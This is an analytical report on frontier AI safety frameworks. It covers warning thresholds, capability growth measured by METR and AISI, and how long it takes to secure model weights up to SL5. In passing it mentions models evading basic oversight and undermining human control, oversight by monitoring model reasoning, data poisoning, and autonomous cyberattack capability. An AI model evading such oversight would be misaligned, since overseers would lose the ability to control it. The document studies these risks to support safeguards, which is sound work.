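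Google also says it may decide on specific safeguards only when a model reaches the level that requires them, which is more worrying for lead time. If it did so for a safeguard that takes eight months to build, the safeguard would be eight months late however early the alert came. Google's usual practice is probably better than this, since Google DeepMind (2025) said that it applies safety and security measures before models reach critical levels, as part of normal development. But the framework doesn't guarantee that any particular safeguard will be among those measures.

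In April 2026 Google added *Tracked Capability Levels* below its critical levels. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. The other covers models that are too good at understanding their situation and evading basic oversight for Google to rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. At that point Google will assess the risk periodically and, if necessary, add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

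Google chose its tracked levels based on the harm possible at those levels, which is less than at the critical level, and it matches the safeguards to that lesser harm. A tracked level can still serve as a warning, since a model will usually reach it before the critical one, but Google does not describe it as a signal to start building safeguards for the critical level. There is also no tracked level for cyberattacks, so the developer in the hacking example could not use one as a warning threshold.

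The wording for AI research has also changed, which affects how much advance warning it provides. In 2024, a model reached the lower critical level if it could significantly accelerate AI research when widely deployed. By 2026, the level required that a model ["has been used"] to accelerate AI development, with progress substantially faster than before.

The newer version is easier for Google to verify but gives less warning, because it depends on what has already happened inside the company.

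Google recommends security level SL3 for that stage and SL4 for the next, at which AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities. Progress would already have accelerated by the earlier stage, which otherwise looks like a natural point to start building SL4. If capability doubled twice as fast as before, the remaining margin would give half as much warning, but building SL4 would take just as long unless the same AI systems sped up the work.

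Other companies use graded levels too. According to METR's comparison, Microsoft rates models from low to critical. A model is at medium if it gives an expert some help with a known weapon. It reaches high if it meaningfully helps someone with an ordinary science education with a known weapon, or helps an expert develop a new one. Meta has moderate, high and critical thresholds, and would stop development at critical if it could not reduce the risk. A company could start work on the safeguards for one level when a model reaches the level below. But the levels differ in who gets help and with what, and there is no obvious way to estimate how many months a model will take to go from helping an expert to helping someone with an ordinary science education. To do that, a company would need to record how long its past models took to make similar advances.

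### Rules from outside the companies

METR's draft *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* comes closer to planning for the time needed to build safeguards. It is meant for developers whose models are still behind the frontier. A developer begins with cheap benchmarks and sets "pre-hazard thresholds" well below the scores of human experts and leading models. On one test of biological laboratory protocols, for example, experts averaged 38.4% and GPT-4o scored 20%. METR leaves the thresholds blank for each developer to fill in.

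When a model crosses a warning threshold, stricter rules apply immediately. The developer must then run thorough tests at every 4x increase in effective compute and at least every six months. Before each large increase in training, it must also make a case, approved by a third party, that the new model will not pass a danger threshold without the necessary safeguards. If it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's capabilities, it stops frontier development.

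The template also asks for work before any threshold is crossed. Developers estimate how much training compute would take their models past the thresholds, and staff send the chief executive regular forecasts of when this may happen, "in order to prepare the organization". A separate security roadmap gives projected dates for reaching particular security levels, in line with expected capability growth. Together, the forecasts and the roadmap would show whether a safeguard was going to be late while there was still time to act.

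METR also asks developers to publish two sets of scores. The first marks the level below which the developer is confident that a model is not dangerous. The second is the developer's best estimate of how a dangerous model would score. Outsiders could see the margin between them and compare it with each new model's results. Publishing these scores would be a useful addition to the largest companies' policies, which give outsiders little to check.

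However, the template covers an easier case than those policies, because a developer behind the frontier can watch what happens to the leaders and copy safeguards they have already built. METR itself cautions that the stricter rules may not be adequate for companies with the most advanced models.

The Frontier Model Forum recognised in its brief that severe risks may take a long time to address, but offered no method for turning that time into a threshold. It also left open how developers should use different thresholds together. It suggested training compute as an initial filter for deciding which models need closer inspection. This could provide some early notice, since a company knows before training starts how much compute it plans to use, but it would miss models that became dangerous through better methods.

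Regulators have begun to ask for some of the missing figures. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment, tests that miss part of what a model can do, and safeguards that fail. They must also estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates but must explain their assumptions.

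The margin in the Code corresponds to the test interval and the allowance for missed capability, but leaves out the time needed to build safeguards. The estimated date could fill this gap, because a company that knows roughly when it will reach the next tier needs only the safeguards' lead time to work out when to start building them. The Code does not require companies to compare those two estimates. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet specific regulatory obligations, would be a natural place to compare them because it has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

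California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess their thresholds, which can have several tiers. A company could therefore include a warning threshold in this framework.

| Rule | What starts preparation | Role of forecasts | Stated margin | Link to construction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A test for the next tier, though work had already begun | Inform executives and the board | 6x effective compute | None; training pauses until security is ready |
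| Google, 2024 | Early-warning tests | Planned for later versions | 6x effective compute or 3 months of fine-tuning | None; hold the model back or add other measures |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Reaching High, or a forecast of Critical | Can trigger Critical safeguards | None | Partial, for AI self-improvement |
| Google, April 2026 | An alert threshold | Look ahead to the next assessment | A "safety buffer" without a number | None |
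| Anthropic, July 2026 | Goals in a public roadmap | Count towards the automated-research threshold | None | Some dated goals, but no stated link to when models will need them |
| METR's template | Pre-hazard thresholds and regular forecasts | Prepare the organisation | Left for the developer to fill in | Security roadmap matched to expected capability |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers | Estimated date of passing the highest tier reached | Required, without a number | None |

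## How fast frontier models approach a threshold

To convert a margin into months, a developer needs to know how fast its models are improving. Nobody has a direct measure of how far a model is from a danger threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level, so forecasters use related abilities instead. By the best-known measure, the length of the tasks frontier models can complete has recently doubled about every four months, compared with an average of about every seven months since 2019.

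### Task length

METR calculates its time horizon, the scale in the running example, from self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), and a program can score the results.

METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from its quality checks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

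P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a human time t, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time at tasks a quarter as long as h.

The horizon is an average over tasks that may vary widely in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. A model whose horizon is well short of a danger threshold might therefore still reliably complete the one long task that makes it dangerous.

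METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and got shorter doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Horizons grow a little over threefold a year if they double every seven months, and 17-fold if they double every 89 days.

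In March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or only a third of a doubling. But lowering the latest points also makes the trend less steep, so the 89-day figure is probably too short. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later used METR's horizons at 80% success to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

A doubling of a model's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. He found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for models than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going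 from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Models crossed most of this easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes. Both figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). A doubling time calculated from 2023 includes this stretch and so makes progress look faster than it was. Recent doublings should be more comparable with one another.

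The doubling time is more reliable than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. No variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error that shifted all the horizons equally would not change the doubling time, but a factor of 2.3 would move the estimated date of crossing a warning threshold by 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at the recent pace. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

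### Models that outgrow the test

To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of such tasks. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of growth at four months per doubling. Lee reported that David Rein of METR publicly stressed how noisy the estimate was.

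In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The developer in the running example had set its warning threshold at 20-hour attacks, so it could not have used the tasks behind the chart to tell whether a model had reached that threshold.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's scale in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

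A working week is also more than Cotra, who now works at METR, had thought likely. In January, her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks have changed. Still, a developer that had planned around a well-informed forecaster's median would have had less time than it expected.

The new set also includes work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. If a danger threshold depends on choosing good research directions, a time horizon measured on software tasks may make the threshold look closer than it is.

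### Hacking

AISI measures hacking ability in a similar way, with tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a web application. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and uses experts' time estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, defines the horizon as the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

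In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially beat both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or an isolated jump. Anyone who set a warning threshold using the November figure would have needed to revise the threshold by February, and perhaps again by May.

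| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 50% success, original estimate | 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months |
| METR, 50% success, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| METR, 50% success, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| METR, 80% success, calculated by AISI | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview |
| METR, November 2026, as Faisal reports | Recent models | About 3.6 months |
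| AISI cyber tasks, November 2025 | Up to November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI cyber tasks, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |

AISI's tasks have a ceiling too. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks on every attempt within this limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

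AISI's "cyber ranges" are closer to a real attack. They are simulated company networks in which the model must plan and carry out a long series of steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a range with 32 steps. In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The newer version was also the first model to complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

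In both ranges the attacker starts inside a small, undefended network, but both of the hacking developer's thresholds involve defended networks. AISI says its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach a particular threshold, or how well these abilities work against defended systems. A developer could learn more from how long its own models took to get from one threshold to the next, as OpenAI's did when they went from High to Critical in cyber in 2026.

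### One score from many benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from over three dozen benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using at least four scores for each model. A broad index depends less on any one set of tasks, and Epoch can keep extending it as models score near the maximum on older benchmarks.

GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, an average gain of just under 12 points a year. Progress sped up after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with six for models without this training.

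In another analysis, Epoch AI found that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, to about 15 points a year. It also found that METR's horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and companies' greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has tested. At 14 or 15 points a year, that implies a doubling time of 4.0 to 4.3 months, close to AISI's calculation from METR's data. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because the conversion is based on the same models' results.

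For a warning threshold, the breadth of the index is also its main drawback. A model can gain points by improving at mathematics without getting better at hacking, and may gain very few if it improves only at hacking. An index of this kind also can't measure how much a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon. METR found exponential growth in several fields outside software, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A developer could perhaps use a growth rate from another field, but it would still have to measure its model's current level directly.

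### Computing power and better methods

Anthropic and Google based their early margins on effective compute. The compute used for the largest models has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year over the past decade or so. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year.

Estimates of the gain from better methods differ widely. The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied the first stage of training in models from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training. It finds that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

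Catching up may be easier than moving ahead, since a follower can copy published methods and train on the output of stronger models. The higher figures therefore probably overstate how fast the leading developer's effective compute grows, and are more relevant to how soon a developer further behind will reach the same threshold. Even at the low end, a 16-fold gain from methods combined with fourfold growth in training compute would multiply effective compute by 64 each year. The 4x increase between Anthropic's early tests would then take four months, instead of six at 15-fold growth.

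Effective compute measures what goes into a model, so it is useful for warning only if the developer knows how much of it a model needs before a dangerous capability appears.

### Jumps between models

Frontier models improve in uneven steps, which trend lines smooth out. On Epoch's index, the best score rose six points between September and December 2024, from o1-mini to o1, which would take about five months at the average rate. It rose only two points over the next three and a half months. According to Cotra, METR's time-horizon estimates rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. At one doubling every four months, that increase would have taken five months, although the estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain.

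The frontier also combines every company's releases, so it rises more smoothly than any one company's models do. A developer that releases two large models a year may make half a year's progress in a single release, even if the industry improves a little each month.

A developer can also improve a model after testing it. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, and AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new release. Developers that run their full tests only on major new models could miss an improvement like this.

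Test results depend on the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work, and on how much computation the tester allows. METR tries several scaffolds on a small group of tasks before it tests a model on the rest. AISI uses a simple scaffold and says that both the scaffold and its token limit lead it to understate what models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges, 40 times the limit in its shorter tests, and finds that performance would probably keep improving with more.

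Even the ranking of models can depend on the settings. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads a popular intelligence index at its maximum effort setting but only ties with its rivals one setting lower. A developer should therefore use one fixed setup to compare its models over time, and a second, with the best tools and a generous budget, to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

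Lower prices have a similar effect to larger budgets. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about three times as many attempts with the newer model, and a test at fixed effort would not show this gain.

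### Benchmark tasks and real work

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon transform work or become dangerous. He points out, as METR does, that the tasks involve no other agents and seldom limit resources or punish mistakes. An intruder on a real network faces defenders, and one careless step can expose the intrusion.

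METR times people who have never seen the system they are working on, so its horizons are a poor guide to what an experienced employee does in a day. The timings may suit cyberattacks better than office work, because a hacker attacking an unfamiliar network is in much the same position as METR's contractors.

Thresholds for automated research are easier to check against real work because that work happens inside the company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed the company's research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of infrastructure code.

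Naam uses such data to argue that the benchmark-based charts are badly wrong. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time at real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's horizons are 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates implied.

How much this slower growth matters depends on the success rate that a threshold requires. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two pairs of figures, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling about every five months, not far from METR's rate. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough because each curve has only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the task lengths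 in the data. OpenAI also cautions that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Models may therefore be getting much better at succeeding sometimes while remaining unreliable. That unreliability would be reassuring about models replacing a research team, but less so about hacking, where an attacker who can try many targets needs only one success.

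### Whether growth accelerated in 2026

By most public measures, industry-wide growth in 2026 appears to have been close to the trend since 2024, or slightly faster. METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is a little shorter than the 4.2 months AISI calculated in the spring. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 for Epoch's. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's figures showed no sign of a slowdown by November.

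The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR published its findings on 5 November after 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with wide uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

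METR's calculation included models that Anthropic had not released, which explains part of the difference from the public trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with otherwise unchanged growth, but that the internal models rule this out. The internal models are the ones that matter for setting warning thresholds, because a developer's staff and agents use them, and a thief could steal them, before the public has heard of them.

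Part of the speed-up may not be real or may not last. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, and METR says growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

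The finding bears on Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which Anthropic would cross if automation doubled the pace. Based on her reading of the report and the policy, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1x to 1.9x, METR's central figures imply that AI alone has brought the pace to about 1.7x, which is close to the 2x threshold but below it. METR's overall range for the acceleration, 1.3x to 3x, allows for either conclusion.

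METR found no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

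## How long it takes to secure model weights

Estimates of how long it would take to protect model weights from the most capable states range from about two to five years. Most are expert judgements or targets, and none comes from a finished project. Even less evidence is available for SL3 and SL4, the security levels developers will reach first.

### Estimates for SL5

The five-year figure has the weakest basis. It comes from *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk Jeffrey gave in February 2024, two years after leaving Anthropic's security team. He said that, according to RAND, some of the research needed for SL5 might take as long as five years, but that he did not know enough to judge whether this was true. An automatic summary of the talk instead gives five years as the time SL5 itself could take. RAND had published only a short interim report by then, and the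 conclusion of its full report, published later that year, mentions "years" without giving a number.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 people at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It expected developers to need help from national security agencies to implement all the SL5 measures. It avoided recommending measures that depended on novel research, so most of the delay should come from development and construction.

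Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that the United States would still be "years away" from being able to protect AI from hostile states if its security suddenly depended on doing so.

Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which brings together security specialists from AI developers, data centre companies and government. In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said the group wanted to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years, and preferably sooner. She also said the work needed to happen in one to two years, because she thought human-level AI might be less than two years away. The shorter figure therefore reflects when developers would need the protection rather than how fast engineers could build it.

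The task force published a first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft sets a target of 2028 or 2029, roughly two to four years later, for the slow preparations only. A developer that has completed them should then be able to activate SL5 within six months.

In May, Anthropic (2026) reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that initial discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks, one part of securing model weights, were feasible within one to two years.

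| Source | Date | Estimate | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey | February 2024 | Up to five years | Some of the research for SL5 | Attributed to RAND; he could not judge it |
| RAND | 2024 | "Years" | Some of the work for higher levels, with SL5 as the example | Expert interviews and literature |
| Thiergart | May 2025 | Three years or less | The option of SL5 | The task force's goal |
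| Nevo | 2025 | "Years away" | Protection from hostile states | His own judgement |
| Thiergart and colleagues | March 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | The option of SL5 | The task force's goal, after workshops with industry |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Probably more than one to two years | Isolated networks | Initial internal discussions |

These estimates are not fully independent. Nevo led the RAND study, Jeffrey was passing on what he took to be RAND's figure, and the task force adopted RAND's levels. Still, none of the people cited in the table expects SL5 to take only months. The developer in the hacking example allowed eight months to rebuild its weight storage, which would be far too short if it needed SL5.

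### SL3 and SL4

For the lower levels, a developer has to estimate the time from the work involved. To reach SL3, as RAND defines it, the developer must store the weights centrally on dedicated machines. Staff can use them only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The developer must also run a programme against insider threats and hire an elite outside team, with access to its systems' design and code, to attack them. It must secure its whole supply chain, including equipment such as air conditioners, and have two independent layers of security so that a single failure does not expose the weights.

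Most of this is software, policy and hiring, which a developer can probably do in its existing buildings. Hiring alone takes time, since RAND wants a security team with experience with state-backed hackers. Jeffrey recalled that in 2022 he was one of two people on Anthropic's security team, both part-time. By February 2024 the team had a few dozen people and planned to double in size soon.

SL4 doubles the number of independent layers to four and relies much more on hardware. At this level, RAND does not trust ordinary software or general-purpose machines at the most critical points. Special hardware has to control every external connection and limit how fast data can leave the weight storage. The developer also has to audit the source code of the hardware in its devices.

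Another SL4 measure is *confidential computing*, which protects data inside a secure part of a chip even while the chip processes it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step. They thought it feasible in the near term, but it was not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND also warned that SL4 might require changes to how data centres are set up, so its lead time depends partly on suppliers and builders.

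RAND generally advises developers to get one security level working well before they invest in the next, except when they must move up several levels within a few years. If a developer follows the general advice, the total lead time is the sum of the lead times for each level.

Two informal impressions give a rough idea of the pace so far. In February 2024, Jeffrey guessed that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. Fifteen months later, Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. If both were right, going from SL2 to SL3 was taking most companies well over a year. Thiergart stressed, however, that companies do not publish this information.

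The pace also reflects companies' goals. Nevo pointed out in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He found no commitment from OpenAI to concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. A company that hurried might reach SL3 or SL4 much faster than these assessments suggest.

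In 2026 developers still described their weight security in general terms. Anthropic wrote in February that it aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It expected its existing measures to remain enough to meet that goal, but would not promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

### Shielded buildings

The task force's draft focuses on measures that developers have to plan years ahead. It doesn't give a separate duration for each one, but it shows which ones have to come before others.

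At SL5, every machine with network access to the weights must be in a "Red Zone", a space that meets parts of the American government's standard for rooms holding secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and two sets of interlocking doors prevent anyone from following an authorised person in.

A nearby spy may be able to recover data from the faint radio signals that electronic equipment gives off, so the rooms need radio shielding and special power equipment. The cabinets that hold the weights need their own 100-decibel shielding, which lets through only one ten-billionth of a signal's power.

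Before a developer can design such a building, it has to decide what it wants to prevent. Stopping theft of the weights requires a different selection from the government standard than stopping sabotage or the theft of research know-how. The developer then has to choose the site, layout, outer fences and controlled areas. Thiergart and colleagues leave some design questions open, such as whether the weights need a separate rack, room or building. A developer that started construction in 2026 would have had to guess the answers.

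It is unclear how far a developer could convert an existing data centre. According to the draft, shielding should be part of the original construction wherever practicable, and nobody can add such capabilities at short notice. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the strongest states. He wanted the government to study which of its own and industry's sites could be converted, and to start with small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them from scratch. He expected full-scale construction to cost tens of billions of dollars.

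The draft lets the developer's own security chief certify the building, which avoids waiting for a government inspector. But Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

### Chips that protect the weights

AI chips sit in ordinary computers, called hosts, which normally have access to the chips' memory. The draft requires chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host. Data arrives encrypted, and the chip blocks the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the data. After the calculation, the chip encrypts the results before restoring the host's access.

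The chip also needs a secret identity key from the factory, encrypted links to other chips and protection against physical tampering. It must run only code with an approved digital signature.

Engineers have to build these features into the chip before *tapeout*, when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell developers to approach manufacturers before the manufacturers settle the chip's architecture. They say that such features take years to develop and that a developer cannot influence a design retroactively. If a developer waits for a warning, the next generation of chips may already be too far along to change.

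Existing chips have some of the necessary protection. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can isolate memory and check code, but they depend on a secure area in the host's main processor to do so. Commercial manufacturers also don't design their chips to withstand physical attacks.

Nobody can add circuits to a finished chip, so converting an existing data centre would probably mean replacing its chips. Software could fill one of the gaps, which is that an attacker who controls the host might combine individually approved operations to smuggle data out. To prevent this, a developer could restrict the chips to running larger blocks of code that it has checked as a whole. The developer could do this without the manufacturer's help, but its own engineers would have more work.

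When the chips arrive, the developer still has to test a sample to check that the protections work. Thiergart and colleagues list whether suitable chips will be available in time for SL5 as an open question.

### Isolated networks

Under the draft, the SL5 network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Within it, the weights are kept in "Weight Enclaves", which are even more isolated and are each housed in a single building. Researchers can run experiments in the wider SL5 network, but any code that touches the weights directly has to pass tests and be signed before it enters an enclave.

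Hardware also limits how much data can leave an enclave. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte a second. An undetected thief inside the enclave would need 23 days to send out the whole file. At 10 kilobytes a second, the theft would take more than six years, but all the model's users would have to share about 2,500 tokens of output a second. The draft suggests saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining results before they leave.

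RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Which view is right depends on how a developer uses its models, so the developer has to redesign its work before it can set a limit.

A developer can reorganise the network on an existing site, but the result won't be SL5 until every access point is in a shielded room. For developers with several sites, the draft allows encrypted links between buildings, with two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, but says it is uncertain whether even these would withstand an attack by a state. Enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to connect directly, and large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted disks. That might rule out training one model across several data centres, in which case the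 developer would need a single site large enough for the whole training run.

Thiergart asked in 2025 whether developers would be able to run models for users at SL5 at all. By October 2026, Anthropic had built prototype isolated environments and planned to put systems for running models into such environments "in the near future". This is more encouraging than Anthropic's doubts in May, but running a finished model is easier to isolate than the research and training that produce the next one.

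### Vetting staff

The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people cleared for the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at all times. Everyone completes a detailed disclosure form based on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the two highest levels, investigators also interview the candidates and their references. People at the highest level repeat the screening every 13 months.

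A developer can start vetting its current employees without waiting for a new building. It has to clear enough people to work in the Red Zone and escort visitors before the zone opens. The draft permits provisional access, with extra controls, while vetting is under way.

The law may cause a longer delay. Thiergart and colleagues question whether companies can monitor staff closely enough under California and Illinois law, and ask how they should vet people from other countries. They also doubt that private vetting can keep out a state's spies. If it can't, developers may need government help or even new legislation, and companies can't control how long that takes.

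Thiergart considered government clearance too slow for the AI industry, which depends on many foreign engineers it cannot replace. Nevo thought stricter screening might require changes to employment law, but noted that American nuclear regulation already provides a precedent.

### Suppliers

A state that cannot break into a developer may try its suppliers. Jeffrey cited the F-35 fighter, whose designs Chinese hackers stole by breaking into less secure companies in the project and moving from there to others.

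The developer first lists its suppliers and assesses how critical each one is. It then writes security requirements into its contracts and makes suppliers pass them on to their subcontractors. When parts arrive, it checks them for counterfeits and tampering, with X-rays if necessary. It may also have to build some critical components itself.

A developer can still inspect equipment it already owns, but it can no longer influence how the manufacturer made the parts. A strict developer might therefore have to replace equipment that works. Moving the whole supply chain to the United States would take too long, according to Thiergart, so developers will need other safeguards to make up for suppliers they can't fully trust.

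Training data also comes from outside, and attackers can plant material in it to corrupt a model. The draft requires a developer to hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening. Building that area is straightforward, but no known screening method reliably stops a sophisticated attacker. Thiergart and colleagues say reliable screening will take research breakthroughs, so nobody can give a lead time for a complete solution.

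| Slow part | What has to come first | Time given | Converting what a developer has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded buildings | Choosing which threats to stop, then the site and layout | Years of advance planning | Unclear; needs a study of existing sites |
| Secure chips | Agreement with the manufacturer before the design is finished | Years | Probably requires new chips |
| Isolated networks | Redesigned work; shielded rooms for full SL5 | Anthropic doubted one to two years would be enough | Partly possible |
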